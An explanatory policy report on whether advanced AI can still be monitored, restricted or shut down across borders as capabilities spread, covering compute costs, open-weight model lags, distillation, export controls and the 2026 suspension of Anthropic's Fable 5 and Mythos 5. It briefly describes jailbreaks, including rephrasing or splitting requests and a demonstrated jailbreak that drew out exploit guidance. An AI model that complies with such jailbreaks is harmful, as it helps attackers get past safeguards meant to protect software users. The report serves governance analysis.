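# Can AI still be monitored, restricted or shut down internationally once advanced capabilities are widespread?

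## What are monitoring, shutdown and usage limits, and what does it mean for a capability to spread?

International AI governance is governments' effort to agree on rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that hold across borders. The proposals range from compulsory safety tests before a new model is released to a halt on building anything more capable than today's models. Most assume that somebody can see who is building or using advanced AI (monitoring), stop it from running (shutdown), and decide who may use it and for what (usage restriction). These powers depend on physical facts about how people make and run AI models, and they don't all fail at the same time as the technology spreads.

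### Weights, training and inference

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Training means feeding the network examples and adjusting the weights whenever it gets something wrong. The weights hold what the model has learned, and they are stored as an ordinary computer file. The model card for *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion weights. The file is about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

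Making the file is the expensive part. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The main stage of training exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. People in the field call this computing power compute, and they measure a training run in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Developers then refine the model with further training, called fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the main stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

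Inference is the running of a trained model, for instance to plan a trip. Running one copy takes little hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) takes tens of thousands of chips, while running each copy takes a few dozen. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a lower estimate of only a few chips per copy. The model Kimi K3 fits in one server with eight of Nvidia's largest chips.

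Training takes far more compute than answering a question because it pushes an enormous body of data through the network and corrects the weights along the way, while answering pushes only the question through. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a single inference takes roughly the square root of the training compute, though this varies a lot. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, one inference would take about 10^13 FLOP, or ten trillion times less. A single inference may produce only the next word, and a long answer takes thousands of them, but even that is a tiny fraction of the training compute.

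Across all users, though, inference now takes up most AI compute, because so many people use the same models at once (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). A government that watches large data centres can therefore notice a service with millions of customers and still miss one copy running in a back room. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* raises the possibility that new models will owe more of their ability to extra compute when they are used, in which case each copy would need more chips.

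The developer decides who gets to hold the file. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers owned by the developer or its chosen partners, and everyone else sends requests over a network. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. These models are usually called "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object in *Beyond the Binary* that many such releases leave out the training data or the full code. Without these, people who download a model can change it but can't rebuild it from scratch.

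### The three powers

Monitoring is the ability to find out who is developing or using AI, and on what scale. For example, Executive Order 14110, which US President Biden signed in 2023, required companies to notify the government of any training run above 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Between themselves, countries mostly use monitoring for verification, which means checking that a party to an agreement does what it promised.

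A usage restriction is a rule about who may use a model or for what, enforced by a developer, host or government. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, automatically checks requests to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and it can close offenders' accounts (MIT Technology Review, summarized in *Media Monitor*, 2026). Closing an account differs from shutdown because the model keeps running for everyone else.

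Shutdown means stopping a training run, a model or the chips that run them. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes a last resort for an international agreement. States would power off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the hardware is no longer operating. This would stop any model that needs those chips, but it would also stop all the useful work the chips were doing.

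### From chip factory to user

Many of the proposals start with the chips needed to build AI models. Sastry and colleagues explain that chips are physical objects that people can find, count and withhold, whereas anyone can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models. Very few companies control the supply. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Governance researchers look for control points like these, where a few actors can observe or block what others do. A government can keep a register of chips, or it can refuse to export them, as the United States did in October 2022 when it barred sales of the most relevant chips to Chinese organisations. Because an export ban applies before a model exists, it limits who can build one but not what people do with a finished one.

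The chips then go into data centres. A data centre of the type that trains frontier models draws over 100 megawatts, which makes it hard to hide, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 of that size existed in 2023. Shutdown is simplest here because whoever holds the chips can cut their power or network connection.

During the training run, monitoring means knowing what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors check whether the computing a state declares is what the state claims, and look for computing it hasn't declared. The proposal covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it would catch frontier training but not smaller projects.

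Stopping a training run before it finishes is much easier than dealing with the resulting model. Frontier training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with versions saved during the run. Even if a state deleted them all, it could not prove this to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and so would rather restrict training than try to contain a dangerous model afterwards.

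Control after release depends on whether the developer hosts the model or publishes its weights. A developer that hosts the model keeps all three powers while people use it, because it can log requests, refuse some of them, and withdraw the model altogether. A government has these powers only through its authority over the host, and a foreign government has to ask. If the developer publishes the weights, there is "no undo button", in the words of Özcan and colleagues. Individual copies need so little hardware that the computers running them are extremely difficult to find. Only use on a scale that needs a large data centre remains visible.

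### Three meanings of "widely available"

A capability spreads in a weak sense when many people can use a hosted model. The weights stay with the host, so it can still monitor use and shut the model down. Usage limits become harder to enforce, because a host with millions of users has to rely on automated filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how users can sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Shutdown stays technically easy but becomes unpopular once businesses and armies depend on the service.

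Once many people hold a model's weights, nobody can shut it down, because nobody can reach every copy. Usage limits also mostly stop working, because users can remove the safeguards and ignore the licence. The licence on Meta's open-weight models prohibited military use, and Özcan and colleagues relay the allegation that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. One important form of monitoring still works. The next frontier training run is as visible as before, because most people who download a model lack the chips to train its successor.

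A capability has spread most completely when many actors can train an equivalent model themselves. Monitoring development then fails because the necessary training run has become too small to stand out from ordinary computing. Keeping the original developer's weights secret no longer helps either. Barnett describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model, and concludes that governing AI through compute would then probably be infeasible.

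One of these situations can lead to another. Broad access to a hosted model can help others build a rough equivalent without having the weights. They can do this through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the same abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation can't advance the state of the art by itself because it needs an existing model to copy from. But it speeds up diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to many other actors.

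### The frontier and a fixed level of capability

"Advanced AI" can refer to two targets. One is the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several definitions of the frontier, including the view that the term is hype, but if the frontier is defined by capability, it moves as models improve. The other target is a fixed ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen.

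Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain with a small model why the two come apart. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on training compute and *p* the performance of the resulting AI. Then

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so both functions improve over time. Hold performance fixed, and the money required falls, which lets more actors in. This is the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Now hold the spending fixed instead, and performance rises. This performance effect benefits the biggest spenders as well, so they can stay ahead even while last year's abilities become common. The lead does shrink where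 performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been above 99% accurate since the early 2000s, and there is little left to lead in.

The spread of capabilities affects how many models a rule covers. The usual rule is a compute threshold, which places extra duties on any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed that mark by the end of 2028. If the threshold instead moves with the frontier and covers only models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, the median forecast stays at roughly 15 new models a year, although the uncertainty is wide. A regulator can handle that number. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats 10^26 FLOP as a standard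 that should rise over time, so that it affects only a few frontier systems.

But a single threshold cannot both track the frontier and keep covering a fixed ability. If it rises with the frontier, it stops covering everything below it, including abilities that were alarming enough to regulate two years earlier. To keep covering a fixed ability, it would have to fall as training gets more efficient, and the number of actors under supervision would grow every year.

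Whether a state should focus on the frontier or on a fixed level of capability depends on the threat it fears. The frontier matters if the threat is a rival's breakout, meaning a secret advance by a party that has agreed to hold back, and the few largest developers may be the right ones to watch for a long time. A fixed level matters if the state is worried about terrorists using a capable assistant. For that purpose, control over the leading developers works only during the lag between when a capability first appears and when everyone else has it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills.

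There are three broad views on how to respond. Some think an international agreement is workable. Baker and colleagues, for example, expect that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI if research on the necessary tools makes significant progress. Others think control can only help temporarily, and Pilz and colleagues say that oversight of the biggest developers helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". A third group would put adaptation first, which means reducing the harm a capability can do without limiting access to it. This group can cite the warning in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that nobody can rely on prevention alone once model weights are public.

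## How quickly do advanced AI capabilities spread, and by what routes?

How long control over the leading AI developers works depends heavily on how others can catch up. By most recent measurements, it works for only two to seven months, because somebody then publishes the weights of a model that is nearly as good. If followers could catch up only by training an equivalent model on a much smaller budget, they would need years.

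### How fast does training get cheaper?

As training gets cheaper, more actors can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Suppose the cost of a given level of performance falls threefold every year. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost $33 million next year and about $1.2 million after four years. Few organisations can spend $100 million on a single model, but many universities could find $1.2 million.

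The cost of matching GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, fell about threefold a year. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million for its computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a 3.2-fold fall each year.

A more recent estimate, based on the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* (2026), is somewhat higher. Raw computing power doubles about every two years as hardware improves. Effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra chips, doubles about every eight months. Over one year, hardware contributes a factor of 2^(12/24), or 1.4, and algorithms a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, which together cut the cost fourfold. The $100 million run then costs $25 million after a year and about $390,000 after four. The eight-month figure goes back to work that Ho and colleagues published in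 2024, so the rate may have changed since. Errors in the rate also compound quickly, so that after four years, threefold and fourfold annual reductions give prices that differ by about a factor of three.

The performance effect is just as large. At the fourfold rate, a developer that still spends $100 million four years from now will get what would cost $25.6 billion today. The MIT brief also assumes that the top developer's budget grows 3.6-fold a year, which would raise it from $100 million to about $16.8 billion over the same period. Pilz and colleagues add that the biggest spenders employ many of the best researchers and can keep their discoveries secret, which widens the gap further.

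A developer with a smaller budget can therefore reach the leader's present level, but later. If costs fall fourfold a year, a developer with 1/*k* of the leader's budget gets there after log *k* / log 4 years, which is 20 months with a tenth of the budget and three years and four months with a hundredth. Both figures are probably too low for a newcomer, because they cover only the computing for the final training run and leave out the cost of failed experiments and skilled engineers.

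The formula also assumes that everybody learns of a better algorithm at the same moment. Josephson and colleagues give a reason to doubt this in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), which separates algorithmic advances that help at any scale from those that help only with a great deal of compute. Three advances of the first kind, combined, let a test model reach the same accuracy with about 3.5 times less compute. The second kind, which includes the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, can reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 50 or more. The division is rough, because the test model had only 165 million weights and the larger figures come from earlier papers. If it holds, the developers who spend the most on compute will usually find the biggest savings first.

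### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days each major open-weight model lags behind hosted models. The lag is counted from the release of the first publicly available hosted model that scored at least as high on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published 64 days after Anthropic released the model it matched, Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index, but averages the gap over several months. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which favours open models, estimates how much later open-weight models can complete tasks of the same length, measured in human working time.

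The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking abilities for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave them 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* instead uses Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities.

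| Measured by | Ability | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka's two figures describe the same model. An open-weight model's lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better one, so the lag is always shortest on release day. An average like Epoch AI's also includes the wait for the next one.

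The choice of task makes a bigger difference to the measured gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 2.2 months behind on a general index from Artificial Analysis, the smallest gap that *How far behind is open-source AI?* records for any open-weight model. On AISI's short hacking tasks it was five months behind. On the simulated network it did worse than a hosted model that was seven months older and had not been the best model at hacking in its time. AISI can't tell whether models get stuck on the network because they lack a particular hacking skill or because they fail to keep track of a long plan. The second explanation would matter well beyond hacking, since most valuable work involves long tasks.

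Public tests also seem to make open models look closer to the leading models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are secret. The most likely reason is that developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not. A government estimating how long it has before a dangerous ability appears in open models should probably give more weight to the secret tests.

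It's hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven in 2026. Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The two analyses of general benchmarks also differ on when the gap was smallest. One puts it in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and the other in 2026, with V4 Pro. There are so few models at the top that a single release can change the trend.

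All these lags exclude unreleased models. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI's data list one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but give no score for it. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, followers are three months further behind the true frontier than the table shows. This matters most for a breakout, because a state that advances in secret won't submit its best model to a public leaderboard.

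A lag in months also doesn't show how large the gap in ability is. In April 2026, the hosted models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking skill AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI doesn't assume that open-weight models will repeat those jumps on the usual schedule. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest American hosted models.

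A model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that developers had made public but not yet sent to users.

### By what routes do capabilities spread?

Publishing a model's weights is the fastest measured route by which capabilities spread. The remaining barrier is then hardware, and it gets lower as developers fit similar abilities into smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

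But this route depends on very few developers. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open-weight models, only 23 of which beat every earlier open-weight model. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists four key releases between February and August 2026, all from Z.ai or Moonshot. If these companies stopped publishing or couldn't keep up, the lag of a few months shown in the table would become much longer for everybody else.

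More efficient training explains only part of how quickly capabilities spread. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about an eleventh of its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, as estimated in 2024, an elevenfold reduction in compute should take more than two years. Moonshot needed less than six months, and its model scored 148 on Epoch AI's index against 150 for GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI marks its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. But Josephson describes a similar case. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, took 31 million on more powerful chips. Either algorithms now improve much faster than the 2024 estimate, or Moonshot and DeepSeek had help.

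AI capabilities can spread through distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's answers. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, recounts accusations against Moonshot. In September 2026 Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users linked to the company had tried to extract its models' reasoning. The reasoning is valuable because it shows the student model how to reach an answer.

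These accusations come from competitors, but there is other evidence. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. The reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents.

That shows distillation is common, but not how much it contributes. Its contribution is easier to judge when distillation gets harder. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Constantin reports that Moonshot's work has slowed for the same reason and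 that the company has turned to models from Google and Meta. Distillation therefore seems to save followers significant time, but one company's safeguards lose much of their value while another company's model is nearly as good and easier to copy.

Capabilities also spread through published research. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, attributes Moonshot's success with Kimi K3 to good execution on known methods, from data and algorithms to the tools and practice environments that a model trains with. On this account, the company didn't need a secret breakthrough or stolen methods. All three advances in Josephson's small test are also public, so any developer can use them.

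An idea may also spread years before it becomes useful. Researchers introduced multi-query attention, a way to save memory, in 2019, when models were too small to benefit much. It later became important in much larger models, including Google's PaLM and the open-weight model Falcon. Nobody has cleanly separated the contribution of published research from that of distillation, because the same companies use both. For a follower, though, published research has the advantage that it can't be taken back, whereas a company hosting a model can close the account of somebody who copies it.

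Theft would be faster than any of these routes. Pilz and colleagues list industrial espionage among the ways that capabilities spread. A thief could take an unreleased model and so be ahead of the public frontier. Any estimate of how much theft contributes today is close to guesswork, since neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to disclose it. The other evidence suggests that theft isn't the main route for the companies that publish weights, because a company that held the current frontier model would have little need to send Claude millions of questions. But we can infer little from this about a state that steals a model for its own use and never publishes anything.

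### Will modest developers catch up with the leaders?

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT think the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink to very little. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises their paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, in the same brief that gives the doubling times. They imagine two developers who each start with $1,000. One multiplies its budget by 3.6 every year, while the "meek" one keeps its budget at $1,000. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms.

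The researchers then compare the two models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the right answer. Loss follows a scaling law, which in simplified form is

*L* = *E* + *kC*^(−*a*),

where *C* is effective compute, *k* and *a* are positive constants, and *E* is a floor that no amount of compute can break through. Each further tenfold increase in compute takes less off the loss than the one before. The rich developer pulls ahead at first, then reaches the flat part of the curve. The meek developer keeps improving and closes in from behind. For models with very large budgets, the researchers think the period of greatest advantage may already be over.

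The mathematics is sound if the assumptions hold, but a small difference in loss can still mean a large difference in what a model can do. Pilz and colleagues therefore distinguish performance, which improves smoothly, from capabilities such as writing working code, which may appear abruptly. The MIT researchers note that a slight edge can decide the outcome in competitive settings. They are also unsure whether their mathematical model applies when developers train on synthetic data, or on data chosen to suit what the AI model needs to learn next. An AI model trained this way might learn things that no human text contains. The floor *E* would then be irrelevant, because it describes how well a model can imitate a fixed body of data.

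Their evidence from existing models is also thin. On MMLU, a broad exam in subjects from law to religion, scores level off and weaker models catch up, but this must happen on any test with a maximum score. Commercial models with equal inference budgets have also converged quickly, although the researchers call those data sparse.

The short lags of 2026 provide almost no evidence about whether a developer with $1,000, or even $1 million, could keep up with the frontier. The companies a few months behind it are large and well equipped, although they spend less than the leaders. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights. Moonshot relied on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres to develop Kimi K3, according to a report that Cornelißen (2026) cites in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*.

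Losing access to chips could slow Chinese developers' releases. These companies have been able to rent time on American chips in other countries instead of importing them, but the US Commerce Department restricted this on 19 November 2026. According to Cornelißen, suppliers now need a licence to ship American chips to a foreign data centre if it offers Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The Business Times' sources say the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects that losing all its foreign computing would lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 in the middle of 2027.

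The time between releases could have a large effect on the lag. If Moonshot is 64 days behind on the day of each release, as it was with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and nobody else publishes a better open-weight model, the best open-weight model will be about eight months behind just before each new release if Moonshot releases every six months, and about 14 months behind if it releases every year. Other developers could reduce the lag before Moonshot's next release, but only with a better model than its latest. By the figures Raschka gives, Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, scored lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it didn't reduce the lag.

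These reports rest on anonymous sources, and apart from the missed November date, the delay from the chip rule is still a forecast. The reports do suggest that a lag of a few months depends on continued access to a lot of compute and to other companies' models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that budgets are ceasing to matter.

The leaders may also gain an advantage that followers can't copy from a paper. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* identifies training on live user feedback as the first clear technical area where hosted models could dominate. Companies collect this feedback every day through popular hosted services, but see little of how people use the weights they publish.

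Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. On 23 November Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If that is right, the new restrictions will slow the followers less than the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests.

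## Can a model be withdrawn, or its uses restricted, after release?

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic took its two most powerful models offline worldwide in response to a US government order. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published the weights of GLM-5.2 for anyone to keep.

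### How the US government took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are versions of the same system. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the public could use Fable 5, which has safeguards against uses such as hacking. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to a smaller group.

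On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to disable both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

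Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice. Many people use Claude through another company's product, such as a sales platform or a coding tool, so Anthropic may know the business but not the employee who typed the question. With months of warning, Anthropic could perhaps have made its business customers check their staff, but the letter took effect immediately.

The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw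 the model, and Anthropic refused.

Anthropic said the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that experts already knew about and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. But the law firm Steptoe reports that, in one case, the model also showed how to exploit a flaw.

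Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because the letter gave no details of the threat. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills, which is odd if those skills were the concern. The two sides were already in conflict. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Some observers saw the later order as further punishment.

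The government backed down in stages. On 26 June it allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter that the Commerce Department's AI lab had tested. Anthropic promised to let the government test future models before release, and said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are.

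The government's letter had asked for a usage restriction that distinguished Americans from foreigners. Anthropic could not enforce that distinction that evening, so it shut the model down for everyone. The shutdown was technically trivial, and it worked worldwide because the model's developer was American. A hospital in Canada or a bank in Japan lost access too, and their governments had no say.

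### Is access to a model an export?

The government relied on export law, which it had previously applied to AI chips but never to an AI model. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against supplying military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither had been used before to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

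A bigger difficulty is that people who use a hosted model never receive its weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought the law didn't yet cover such access.

The government could reply that distillation makes access almost as good as possession, because a rival can train its own model on enough of the hosted model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. It compares a hosted model with an ordinary program. US rules don't count giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can take it apart and recover some of the original code. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government.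 He suggests that some of the model's answers could be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't mention particular answers.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the US government on 23 June, arguing that it had exceeded its authority. If that argument is right, the government needs a new law before it can rely on this power again.

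Export law is much better suited to controlling model weights than access to models, but it exempts material that is already public. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted open-weight models, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before it took effect. American export law is therefore strongest over models that their developers still control, and has almost no effect on models whose weights are already public.

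### GLM-5.2 and the limits of withdrawal

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell it. Lawfare reports that the company advertised borderless access, since any business could download the model and run it on its own hardware. Z.ai didn't need to check users' nationality. If the Chinese government had ordered a withdrawal the next day, Z.ai could have removed its download page and switched off its hosted service, but every existing copy would have kept working.

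The suspension of Fable 5 can't have caused this release, because nobody trains and prepares a large model overnight, but it helped publicize the release. Zhipu's founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models", according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*.

R Street, a think tank that defends open-source software, argues that restricting a model doesn't restrict the capability. Its main example is an earlier version of Mythos, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reported comparable results from running older open-weight models in parallel on the same programs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had already announced which programs contained serious flaws, so the firms knew where to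 look.

R Street also puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models, but CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest hosted models. Taking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline probably deprived attackers of capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere at the time. Defenders lost access too, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks the suspension hurt them. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* describes an open letter against the order that security researchers organised within two days.

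### The dispute over Kimi K3

The next test was Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot launched it as a hosted model on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). During those eleven days, only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have kept the weights private. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released publicly.

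Washington could act only on the people and companies around the model. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which would restrict what American companies may supply to it, and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that sanctions were "on the table".

More than 230 companies and organisations opposed broad restrictions in a letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' models, that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model, and that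 a few hosted models would be single points of failure. The letter seems right about the last point, since the Fable suspension had just provided an example.

Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open weights, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied it. According to *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by a supporter of open weights, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said that all sufficiently capable models, open or hosted, should have to pass safety tests.

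The letter also supports testing, so the two positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. The difference arises when a model fails a test. The developer of a hosted model can add a filter, limit the model to vetted customers and try again, much as Anthropic did in June. The developer of an open-weight model can only retrain it or keep it private, because users can remove any filter. The same test would therefore burden open-weight developers much more, even if the rule treated everyone alike. Anthropic sells hosted models and would gain from this, while Nvidia and the cloud companies earn money whenever customers run their own models. But commercial interest doesn't explain everything, because OpenAI and Google also sell hosted models, yet they signed the letter.

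By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases, support for American open-weight models and technical defences against distillation.

### Which control points remain after publication?

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a ban on open weights is feasible. That depends on which chokepoints the ban relies on.

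Download sites are the most obvious place to restrict a released model. Most people get open-weight models from a few platforms such as Hugging Face, and Tech Policy Press points out that a US ban can reach these platforms. A platform can easily delete the original file, but the modified versions that users publish are harder to find. Cheung and Wang count more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face that derive from Alibaba's Qwen.

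The best open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many users pay a hosting company to run the model for them. That company has as much control over its service as Anthropic has over Claude. If a government made hosting companies liable, most would probably comply quickly, though a foreign one might not.

Other customers rent chips from a cloud company and load their own copy of a model. The company knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but not necessarily what they are running. It can cut off a customer that its government has named. Finding a customer who misuses a model is much harder if the government hasn't named them, especially if they need only one server.

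Commercial users are easier to influence, but they were also the least likely to attack anyone. A bank or a hospital won't build its business on a model that could get it sued, and a ban on government purchases of a model also discourages suppliers who want government contracts from using it.

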